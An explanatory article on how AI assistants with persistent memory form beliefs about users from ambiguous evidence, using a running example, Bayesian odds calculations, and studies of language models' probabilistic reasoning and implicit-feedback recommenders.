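# How AI assistants with memory should learn about a person from slow and ambiguous evidence

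## What an assistant with memory believes about its user

An AI assistant with memory keeps information about a person after a conversation ends and uses it in later ones, as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now do. This information is the assistant's persistent memory. It is part of the user model, which is everything a system holds about one person that affects how it treats them, whether in written notes or implicit in its processing. For example, a user model could include a note that reads "vegetarian, lives near San Francisco" and an unrecorded tendency to give that person shorter answers than someone else.

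Saying that an assistant "believes" something about its user is shorthand for saying that it holds the information and would answer differently without it. A belief in this sense can be true but poorly justified, like a lucky guess.

Some of an assistant's beliefs about its user come directly from what the user says about themselves, but it has to infer many others. Suppose a new user, Mara, asks for help with a program in her first session, and three times that evening she asks for "just the code, no explanation". She may generally want terse answers, or she may like explanations but have been on a deadline.

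Mara's wording is the same on either reading, but her intent, meaning what she is trying to achieve with the request, may differ. If she dislikes explanations, she wants only working code, both tonight and next month. If she is on a deadline, she wants to get through tonight and might be glad to understand the code tomorrow.

The assistant can learn which kind of user Mara is from two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement or correction the user states, such as "that was too long". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers a judgement, such as rephrasing a question, leaving or coming back. Mara's three requests are explicit feedback about the answers she wanted that evening, but they are only a clue to her general tastes, which she didn't state.

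### From Grundy to present assistants

Programs were guessing about their users long before chatbots. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that recommended novels to strangers based on a few words of self-description. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) proposed doing this with stereotypes, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together. Grundy matched a reader's description to a stereotype, which then supplied traits the reader had never mentioned. This was quick, but it filled the model of the reader with uncertain guesses, some of which contradicted one another, so Rich also had to work out how the program should resolve the conflicts.

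In *Building and Exploiting User Models* (1979), Rich described experiments in which stereotypes contributed significantly to useful models of readers, despite being "inherently imperfect". In *Users are individuals* (1983), she argued that people often vary too much for the older practice of designing a system around one typical user.

A stereotype was supposed to be a first approximation, so designers had to decide what should replace it and when. Some designers in the 1980s kept observed facts separate from default assumptions and had the program withdraw a default when an observed fact contradicted it. Kobsa (1993) listed the need to revise assumptions about users as one reason the field was adopting techniques from artificial intelligence.

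The language models behind present assistants don't need hand-built stereotypes. They can write a plausible description of someone from any conversation, in ordinary prose. The older designs kept facts separate from guesses, but prose doesn't do this by itself, so whoever builds the system has to add that separation.

### How a conversation becomes a memory

A language model writes its answer from the text in its input, and on its own it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. To carry information over, a memory system has to extract it from a conversation, store it, reconcile it with what is already stored, and add it to the model's input when it would be useful.

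The first step is extraction, which means choosing the details to keep. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, instructions the user has typed into the settings, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The system does not retain every detail, so some process has to keep "vegetarian" from a recipe and drop the rest. From Mara's first session, it could extract her programming language, what the program was for, how late it was, and the three requests.

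Systems differ in when they write memories. ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024 and now calls saved memories, wrote them only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of the rebuilt system, concedes that using the first version could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Mara gave no such cue, so the 2024 system would probably have kept nothing about the kind of answers she likes.

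In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that goes through many past chats and writes memories from them without being asked. It can catch what people mention only in passing, which is most of what they reveal about themselves. It could also save an interpretation of Mara, even though she never asked the assistant to remember anything.

The assistant then has to reconcile new material with what it has already stored. Saved memories were separate items in a list, and they tended to go out of date. A note about an upcoming trip, for example, stayed the same after the trip was over. Dreaming rewrites such notes, so that in OpenAI's example "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". For its first year, dreaming only supplemented the list of saved memories. The rebuilt version, reported in *ChatGPT's memory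 is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 4 June 2026), can work without the list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a continuous prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

Merging can also remove evidence. For example, it can replace a record of what happened, "Asked three times on one evening for code without explanation", with a conclusion, "Prefers code without explanation". The conclusion is shorter and fits a profile better, but it omits the reason to doubt it, which is that all three requests came on one evening.

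The last step is retrieval. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the response. It adds the text it selects to the model's input, alongside the new message. A single remark can be enough to influence a reply. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Remembered details can also shape the queries that the assistant sends to a search engine.

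The four steps could go like this for Mara. A background process reads her first session and writes that she prefers code without explanation. Three weeks later, when she has no deadline, she asks how to set up a database. The system retrieves the line as relevant and gives her a block of commands with no explanation. She could find and correct the line in her memory summary if she thought to look.

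Claude and Gemini do the same jobs at different times and with different material. Claude now saves memory as separate topics during a conversation, so a deadline someone mentions in one chat is available in the next, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Its older system, which some Enterprise customers still have, writes a summary across chats and updates it every 24 hours. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and by default it stores nothing on subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers includes communication preferences and working style, which would cover Mara's three requests. Gemini can use a wider range of evidence. According to Google, eligible users can let it use their Gmail, photos, search records and YouTube history, and Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a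 step in which the system determines whether past chats, instructions or connected apps could help with an answer. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists prompts and files as information that the user provides, but includes "chat summaries and personalised insights" in the content that Gemini generates.

Users can also transfer one assistant's beliefs about them to another company's assistant. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* explains how to have another assistant summarise a user's preferences and then paste the summary into Gemini. Anthropic offers a similar experimental import. If Mara switched assistants this way, the new one could get the line about code without explanation but not the session it came from, unless she also uploaded her full chat history.

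### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by three aims. The first is to carry useful context forward. Someone who has described their underwater camera equipment should be able to ask what to buy for "my photography setup" and get compatible products. The second is to follow preferences and constraints, so that a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The third is to stay current, so that a person who has flown home from Singapore stops getting takeaway suggestions for Singapore. For each aim, OpenAI builds test prompts whose right answer depends on something in the user's past, and scores whether the reply uses it correctly.

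| Share of test prompts handled correctly | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: rebuilt dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying facts forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Most of these figures appear in The Decoder's account. The 2025 score for preferences comes from Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The Decoder gives no 2024 score for staying current, but a list of notes that is never revised would probably do badly on questions where time has passed.

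The improvement is large on all three measures, but the 2026 system is still wrong on about a quarter of the prompts where the passage of time matters, and on slightly more of those that depend on a preference. The company also ran these tests on its own product, and they measure how well successive versions met the aims it had set.

None of the three aims covers whether an inference about the person was justified. The tests start from a fact in the user's history and check whether the reply fits it. That works for "I'm vegetarian", because the user said so. It also works for what OpenAI calls implicit preferences, because they still rest on something the user explicitly said. In OpenAI's example, a user who says "I live near San Francisco" should get local suggestions.

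In one of OpenAI's own demonstrations, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT already has three details from earlier travel planning: the user enjoys wildlife photography, wants strong air conditioning and prefers quiet dinners to crowded bars. The sample reply advises against food-stall centres on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may once have said exactly that, or the system may have overgeneralised from a liking for quiet dinners. A reader of the demonstration cannot tell which, and a score for following preferences would not distinguish the two cases either, because it takes the preference as given.

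Suppose Mara's assistant has recorded "prefers code without explanation" and a test checks whether its next answer respects that preference. The assistant would pass by replying with only code, even if it had inferred the preference wrongly. To test the inference itself, an evaluator would need to use histories that support more than one interpretation and give credit to a system that keeps those interpretations open.

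### Ambiguous and delayed evidence

Mara's first session is ambiguous evidence, meaning an observation that fits two or more readings of the person about equally well. Someone who never wants explanations would write "just the code, no explanation", and so would someone with forty minutes left before a release. Her request was clear, and the assistant was right to follow it that evening, but she didn't say whether it applied to one answer, that whole evening or everything she will ever ask about code.

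A request from Mara on a quiet afternoon might settle the question. If she asked why the code worked, the deadline explanation would become much more likely, but it would become less likely if she again asked for code alone. She may not return for weeks, though, or may return only when she is in a hurry again.

The other difficulty is delay. Suppose the assistant adopts the terse reading and gives Mara bare code for two months. She pastes it in, it runs, and she closes the window, just as a satisfied user who dislikes explanations would. If the reading is wrong, the harm may show only when the program breaks and she cannot repair it because she never learned how it worked. Evidence that arrives long after the action it concerns is called delayed feedback. Because of the delay, two months without a complaint could mean either that there is no problem with the answers or that the program has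 not broken yet.

Even when evidence about the assistant's belief arrives, it may not look like evidence. Mara is more likely to paste in an error message and ask for a fix than to write that the assistant misjudged her in the first week. She may be in a hurry, and she may add "just the code".

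## How far one observation should move a belief

Mara's assistant has to decide how strongly three requests for bare code in one evening support the idea that she never wants explanations. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives an answer. It starts from the prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before an observation, and ends with the posterior, which is its probability after taking the observation into account. With two competing hypotheses, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

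*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2/3.

Suppose the probability that Mara asks for bare code is 0.8 if she is terse by habit and 0.4 if she likes explanations but was on a deadline. The second figure is lower because some people in a hurry still want a line or two of explanation. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so one request for bare code doubles the odds that she is terse by habit. If the two readings were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is terse by habit rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

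The strength of an observation as evidence depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two readings. The more ambiguous the observation is, the closer this ratio is to 1. Almost any user would paste in the code and close the window, as Mara does. If that has probability 0.9 under both readings, the ratio is 1, and the belief should not change however often she does it.

The prior matters too. If only one user in five is terse by habit, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the same request raises them to 2 to 4, a probability of 0.33. For a new user, an assistant can only take its prior from other people, as Grundy did with its stereotypes. After that, each posterior serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence, as *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains.

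### Three requests or one

If Mara's three requests were independent, each would double the odds, giving 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. Independence here means that if we already knew which kind of user Mara is, one terse request wouldn't help us predict whether the next would be terse. That could be roughly true of requests on three separate days. It is unlikely within one evening, because whatever made her ask the first time was probably still affecting her when she made the other two requests.

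In the extreme case, her mood that evening determined all three requests. The probability of seeing three terse requests is then the probability of a terse evening, which is 0.8 on one reading and 0.4 on the other. The ratio is 2 instead of 8, and the posterior is 0.67.

Suppose Mara asks "why does this work?" on two later days when she has no deadline. If someone who is terse by habit would ask this with probability 0.2, and someone who likes explanations with probability 0.6, each question cuts the odds that she is terse by habit to a third of what they were.

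| Probability that Mara is terse by habit | Evening counted as three observations | Evening counted as one observation |
|---|---|---|
| After the first evening | 0.89 (8 to 1) | 0.67 (2 to 1) |
| After one "why?" | 0.73 (8 to 3) | 0.40 (2 to 3) |
| After two | 0.47 (8 to 9) | 0.18 (2 to 9) |

An assistant that counted the evening once should now expect Mara to welcome explanations. One that counted it three times is still undecided, even though it gave both "why?" questions their full weight. Double counting can therefore make a first impression hard to change, even if the assistant never misreads contrary evidence. The effect grows quickly with the number of requests. If Mara had made ten that evening, an assistant that treated them as independent would reach odds of 1,024 to 1. It would then need seven "why?" questions to fall below even odds, compared with one if it had counted the evening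 once.

People also make this mistake, which is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI system's agreement with their own judgement as independent confirmation, even though both judgements rest partly on the same information.

Most real cases lie between full independence and exact repetition. For measurements with normally distributed errors, *k* observations whose errors have correlation ρ count as *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. As a rough guide for Mara, three requests with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones, which gives odds of about 2.8 to 1. At that correlation, no number of requests in one evening could count as more than two independent ones.

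Some current models can apply this kind of discount almost perfectly if the prompt tells them how the evidence is related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave language models problems with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issued three reports. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that ran without extended reasoning, overcounted. When a source's three reports were bound to be identical, it counted them as about 2.9 reports instead of one.

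But an assistant with memory rarely knows the correlation. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, Opus came that close in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the researchers still scored the answers against a calculation that used the withheld numbers.

A cautious designer could have the assistant count each source, or each evening, only once. Shao and colleagues tested a similar instruction, and its effect depended on the model and the evidence. It helped Haiku when the reports were copies of one another, but it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because it discarded information. For a memory system, counting each evening once is probably still the safer default. If Mara really is terse by habit, she will be terse on other evenings too, and the assistant will learn this only a little later.

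The way a system divides its notes can also change how much they count. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence either as one record or as four. Splitting text from one source into four records raised the models' support for the side it favored by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging text from four sources into one record lowered that support by 9 to 32 points. They used documents and arguments rather than notes about a user, but the result suggests that three separate notes about Mara's evening could outweigh a single note with the same content.

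An assistant's summary of that evening is also not new evidence, even if a later summary repeats it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train models so that repeated and relayed reports do not inflate a belief. The method requires someone to link each report to its origin. A profile line like "Prefers code without explanation" has no such link unless the memory system keeps one.

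### Why the order of the evidence should not matter

After several independent observations, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by all the likelihood ratios. The order of multiplication does not change the product, so an ideal learner reaches the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in. If Mara had asked her two "why?" questions first, the odds would have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9. The hurried evening would then have raised them to 2:9, which is again a probability of 0.18.

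This holds only for a fixed trait. If Mara's tastes can change, recent evidence deserves more weight and the order matters again.

Lock-in is the persistence of an early belief about a user despite later evidence that should have overturned it. It is hard to tell from justified confidence without a standard, and for fixed traits the ideal learner provides one. Suppose Mara had asked for bare code on ten separate, unhurried days. The odds that she prefers it would be 1,024 to 1, and two later "why?" questions would lower the probability only to 0.99, so an assistant would be right to keep giving her bare code. If she had asked for it on only a single hurried evening, the same two questions should lower the probability to 0.18, and an assistant that still gave her bare code would be locked in.

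An assistant's updating can also be checked without exact likelihoods by giving it the same evidence about a fixed trait in two different orders. If it ends up with different beliefs, at least one of them is wrong. Passing this check doesn't show that the belief is right, because the assistant that counted Mara's evening three times would reach the same wrong value, 0.47, in either order.

The order in which people see evidence often affects what they conclude from it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn in which people gave too much weight to what came first or last. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that order can also affect a language model. Given the same observations in different orders, a standard statistical learner always ended in the same state, but the language model could reach different outcomes.

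### The flight experiment

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nature Communications, 2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues measured how far language models fall short of an ideal learner when they infer a person's tastes from choices. Simulated users chose flights described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user could have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or none. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 after excluding the user who is indifferent to everything.

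In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers.

The ideal learner began by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it ruled out every user who would have picked a different flight, then based its next recommendation on the average preferences of the rest. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

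| Correct recommendations | After round one | After round five |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the models barely improved after the first round. The weakest were so close to random guessing that they seem to have learned very little from the choices, rather than locking in a firm first impression. Giving Gemma 2 9B thirty rounds instead of five didn't help. Telling it the ideal learner's estimate of the user's preferences didn't help either, so it also had trouble using a belief it was given.

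The untrained Gemma also did worse with users whose tastes were further from its prior expectations. For example, an assistant that assumes everyone wants short flights will tend to give worse recommendations to someone who prefers long ones.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on example conversations in two ways. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the flight the ideal learner would have guessed at that point, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Training on the guesses worked better. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 76%, compared with 61% when it was trained on correct answers. Llama 3 8B reached 75% compared with 62%, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68% compared with 53%.

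An ideal learner's guesses make better training examples than correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. After one round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the assistant has had no chance to discover, so training on correct answers rewards a model for answers the evidence couldn't support. The ideal learner's guess depends only on the evidence so far, so it shows how much that evidence supports.

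The training carried over to other tasks. Neither version of Gemma had been trained on hotel recommendations, but the one trained on guesses scored 66% on them and the one trained on answers scored 53%. On a shopping task with real products, the scores were 73% and 61%.

With 500 real people as users, every model's accuracy fell, including the ideal learner's, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. The untrained models started out well with these users, probably because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices. An assistant's early accuracy can therefore come from knowing what most people like rather than from learning about its user.

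### What newer models can do

The models in the flight experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can do much better when they are given all the probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). They invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and told the models how likely each experimental result was for each kind. The models updated badly when they had to answer immediately, but when they could reason first, their posteriors were close to exact, and Gemma 4 31B identified the right protein as well as an ideal learner. In a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results at first, but matched the ideal learner once the researchers let it run code.

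An assistant that has to reply within seconds may not reason at such length about its user. A background process that writes memories has more time, since nobody is waiting for it.

But nobody gives an assistant a list of probabilities for Mara, and the evidence from less tidy tasks is more mixed. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 50 film ratings from a simulated user who belonged to one of four types. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but they weren't reliably better at predicting the user's next rating. Between the smallest and largest versions of Llama 3, the distance from the ideal learner fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 100 means none. These models are also older, but the result shows that a correct belief about a user doesn't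 guarantee a suitable answer.

Some newer models also act before they have evidence. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested assistants on tasks such as choosing flights for simulated travellers. GPT-5.5 recorded a flight in its first reply in 19 of 67 cases, and 11 of those flights were wrong. In one case, it chose a Southwest flight before the traveller had stated any preference, and the traveller turned out to want American Airlines and lounge access. The flights and other options it recorded later were nearly always good. Most of the 19 models in the main comparison rarely or never chose so early.

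Models also have trouble with long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing strategic games could update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but did so less well as the games went on. None of these studies repeats the flight experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. Together they suggest that such models can do the arithmetic, but find it harder to decide which hypotheses to consider and how much weight to give the evidence.

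### Does the trained model hold a belief?

A model could learn to recommend the right flights without keeping any estimate of what the user wants. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an estimate inside the models from the flight experiment, mainly Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the ideal learner's guesses matched the ideal learner's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers and close to chance for the untrained model.

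The researchers then shuffled the first four rounds. This made no significant difference to either trained version, including the less accurate one, which had learned from correct answers. We would expect this of a learner that treats tastes as fixed. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one also made no significant difference, but replacing three lowered agreement with the ideal learner.

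Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a model's internal activity. From the middle layers onward, the probes could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from both trained versions. The estimate was closer to the ideal learner's in the version that had learned from guesses.

A model can contain information that it never uses, so they also tried changing the belief. They took the average internal activity from conversations that strongly indicated a preference, such as for cheap flights, and blended it into other conversations. They then checked whether the model changed or kept its recommendation as the ideal learner would have. The version that had learned from guesses scored 77% on this test, while the version that had learned from correct answers scored 52%, close to chance.

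When the version that had learned from correct answers received the other version's beliefs, its score rose from 52% to 61%. Better beliefs helped, but it still didn't use them as well as the other version did. In another test, the researchers fed each version's decoded beliefs into the ideal learner's procedure for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the ideal learner by 9 percentage points for the version that had learned from correct answers, but by only 2 points for the other, which was already making nearly full use of its beliefs.

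This is good evidence that training can give a model something that works like a belief about its user, though it comes from small models and one highly structured task. Changing a recommendation also required altering many positions and layers at once, so an auditor could not look up this belief-like state in any single place in the model.

### When nobody can list the hypotheses

The designers of the flight experiment could list every possible user, but nobody can list all the possibilities for Mara. She might want explanations about databases but not about web pages, or she might be passing the code to a colleague who already understands it. Qiu and colleagues could not build an ideal learner for their shopping task because the possible preferences were too many and too hard to define. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 are also invented. A critic could reasonably say that Bayes' rule only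 makes guesses about a person look precise.

The exact numbers sometimes matter less than they seem to. Suppose the likelihood ratio for a terse request is between 1.5 and 3, and the ratio for a "why?" question is between 1/4 and 1/2. If the assistant counts the first evening once, the probability that Mara is terse by habit is between 0.09 and 0.43, so every combination favours giving her explanations. If it counts the evening three times, the range is 0.17 to 0.87. In this example, deciding how many observations there were matters more than choosing exact likelihoods.

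A designer who distrusts the likelihoods can also weaken them by moving every ratio closer to 1. The assistant then learns more slowly but is less likely to become certain by mistake. Avoiding probabilities of zero is especially important, because no later evidence can raise them. The ideal learner in the flight experiment permanently ruled out any hypothesis about the user that predicted a different choice, so a single careless choice could eliminate the correct one. This is probably one reason the models that learned from its guesses outperformed it with real people.

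The assistant can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of. Suppose it gives the catch-all 0.10 and splits the rest equally between the two readings of Mara. She then asks for a diagram on two separate days. Each request has probability 0.02 on either reading and, say, 0.2 under "something else". The probability of the catch-all rises to 0.53 after the first request and 0.92 after the second, a clear sign that both readings are missing something. The weakness of this method is that the 0.2 is hard to justify, because "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular.

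The assistant then has to replace the catch-all with a specific explanation. Filbry and colleagues tried a version of this with twenty questions, where the answer could be any animal. The model kept a short list of candidates, removed some and added others after each question, and judged every candidate against all the answers so far. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. An assistant could do the same with explanations of Mara's behaviour, but only if its memory kept what she did as well as what it concluded from it.

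Even with a good list of hypotheses, the exact calculation may be too slow, so designers use approximations. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) built a program that stores its belief in a simple mathematical form. After each answer, the program finds the belief of that form closest to the exact posterior. The program also uses weakened likelihoods, so an answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its probability without ruling it out.

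They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the program, including writing down its current belief before acting on it. One task was to recommend a film after asking a simulated user to compare ten pairs of other films. On a scale where 0 is the user's favourite among the available films and 1 is their least favourite, the model's average recommendation improved from 0.50 to 0.10, close to the program's 0.07. Models trained on the program's questions and recommendations but not its written beliefs gathered much of the same information but often failed to use it to choose well.

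This skill was narrower than the one in the flight experiment, which carried over to hotels and shopping. When Li and colleagues left one kind of task out of the training, the model showed little ability to do it. A model that has learned this way to infer someone's taste in films may need further training before it can infer how much explanation Mara wants with her code.

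## Ambiguous evidence: what choices, silence and complaints show

Much of what users do is ambiguous evidence because it is about equally likely under competing explanations (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Mara closing the window after she pastes in the code is one example.

### Ambiguity and noise

Noise is a different problem, because a noisy signal points the right way on average but is often wrong in a single case. Suppose people who dislike explanations skip them 60% of the time, and people who like them skip them 40% of the time. Each explanation Mara skips multiplies the odds that she dislikes them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each one she reads divides the odds by 1.5. If the odds start out even, they rise to about 5 to 1 after she skips 12 explanations out of 20, and to more than 3,000 to 1 after she skips 60 out of 100. Repetition averages out the noise, provided the observations are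 independent.

Repetition doesn't make ambiguous evidence clearer, and it can mislead the assistant because small errors in the assumed likelihood ratio compound. If the true ratio for closing the window is 1 and the assistant uses 1.05, a hundred closed windows will move it from even odds to about 130 to 1.

An observation can also be clear about one question and ambiguous about another. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to write an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and replied with one word, "SHORTER". The user clearly found the bio too long, but it is unclear whether they like short answers in general or only needed this text to fit on Instagram.

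### Trait, situation or another person

A request can come from a lasting trait of the user, their current situation, or someone else's needs. Wu (2026), in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, points out that "clean up this email" from the same person may call for one result on a Monday and another on the Friday before a board presentation, because the situation has changed.

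*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives another example, in which a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Most people would conclude that the user is vegan, but the user could also be trying the diet for a month or cooking for a guest.

A request on a quiet afternoon would help the assistant tell whether Mara wants bare code out of habit or because of a deadline. But if she was passing the code to a colleague, she will want it bare whenever they work together, busy or not. The assistant can learn most when the possible causes predict different requests, and very little from another late evening. It could also ask her, though that would interrupt her.

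### The signals and their rival readings

Most of the signals an assistant gets in ordinary use have at least one plausible rival reading.

| Signal | Usual reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | The answer was good | The user is being polite or ending the chat |
| Silence | The user is satisfied | The user has given up, or has not tried the answer yet |
| Rephrasing a question | The first answer missed the point | The answer gave the user a better idea of what to ask |
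| Abandoning a chat | The assistant failed | The user had what they needed, or the phone rang |
| Copying an answer | The answer was useful | The user wants to check it, or show someone a mistake in it |
| Thumbs-down | The answer was bad | The answer was right but too long, too blunt or unwelcome |
| Request made for someone else | The user likes this kind of thing | The other person does |

Even praise can be a poor guide to what makes a good answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. In the one gathered on a site where people compare models, the prompts that led to praise were of lower average quality than randomly chosen prompts. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules, and who praised it for giving them what they wanted to encourage it to continue.

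Ratings show more clearly whether the user was pleased, though a thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong. They can also be too high. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the ratings people gave chatbots with their answers in an interview about the same experience. It found that the ratings were much more lenient and correlated only weakly with the feelings expressed in the interviews. Software scored those feelings from the text, so some of the mismatch may come from the scoring.

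### A preference and a confidence

Designers of recommender systems faced this problem long before chatbots, because most people never rate what they watch or buy. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for a television service from four weeks of viewing on about 300,000 set-top boxes. Someone may watch their favourite film once and a fairly good series every week, so they could not treat the amount of viewing as a measure of liking. They turned each viewing record into two numbers.

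The first is a preference, *p*, which is 1 if the household watched any of a show and 0 if it watched none. The second is the confidence in that preference:

*c* = 1 + α*r*

Here *r* is how many times the household watched the show, and α sets how fast confidence grows. Hu and colleagues found that α = 40 worked well. With that value, a show the household never watched has *p* = 0 and *c* = 1. If the household watched 70% of a show, *p* = 1 and *c* = 29, and if it watched the show twice, *p* = 1 and *c* = 81.

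The system then looks for predictions that keep the squared errors small after multiplying each one by its confidence. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for both an unwatched show and one the household watched twice. Both squared errors are 0.25, but multiplying by confidence leaves the unwatched show's at 0.25 and raises the watched show's to 20.25. The system therefore gives priority to predicting what people watched, and treats what they didn't watch as a weak hint of dislike.

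To test this, Hu and colleagues ranked all the shows for each household, then checked the positions of those it watched for the first time in the following week. An average position of 0% would be perfect and 50% would be random. Ranking by popularity gave 16.5%. A model that used raw viewing amounts as preferences reached 13.4%, one that used only the yes-or-no preference reached 10.5%, and one that also used confidence reached 8.6%. These tests used a logarithmic version of the formula because some boxes had recorded the same show for hours every day.

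Confidence in this model grows with repetition, which makes sense when the other possible explanations are one-off events, such as buying a gift, but less sense when they also recur. If Mara has a job with constant deadlines, fifty requests for bare code would give a confidence of 2,001, even though either her taste or her workload could explain them.

People often leave the television on while they do something else or sleep, so Hu and colleagues treated later shows after a change of channel as weaker evidence of interest. They halved the weight of the third show and cut the weight of the fifth almost to nothing. An assistant could similarly give less weight to requests made late at night or just before a release. Correcting for several people sharing an account would be harder. Predictions for the heaviest viewers were hardly better than for most others, and Hu and colleagues suspected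 that many of these "viewers" were whole families.

### What the user never saw

People can only choose from what they have seen. This creates exposure bias, in which a system treats lack of exposure as lack of interest. Someone who didn't watch a show may have disliked it, never heard of it, or been watching something else at the time.

A related problem is position bias, which means that people choose items near the top of a list partly because they are near the top. Suppose 80 people look at the first item and 20 get as far as the fifth. If 40 click on the first and 12 on the fifth, the first gets more clicks, but only 50% of the people who saw it clicked on it, compared with 60% for the fifth. Dividing clicks by the number of people who looked corrects the bias, if the designer has a good estimate of that number.

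An assistant can create exposure bias by limiting what it shows a person. If it gives Mara only bare code for two months, her acceptance shows that she finds bare code tolerable, but not that she prefers it to code with an explanation, because she never saw the explained version.

A missing action is also stronger evidence in some settings than in others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider what it means when a user doesn't copy an answer. People often copy good answers to factual questions into their notes but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in the habit of copying that kind of answer.

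Not copying an answer is fairly strong evidence that a user disliked it if they usually copy answers they like, but almost no evidence if they rarely do. Suppose a user has a 70% chance of liking an answer and never copies answers they dislike. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, not copying one lowers the chance that they liked it to 32%. If they copy only 10% of the conversational answers they like, not copying one lowers the chance only to 68%.

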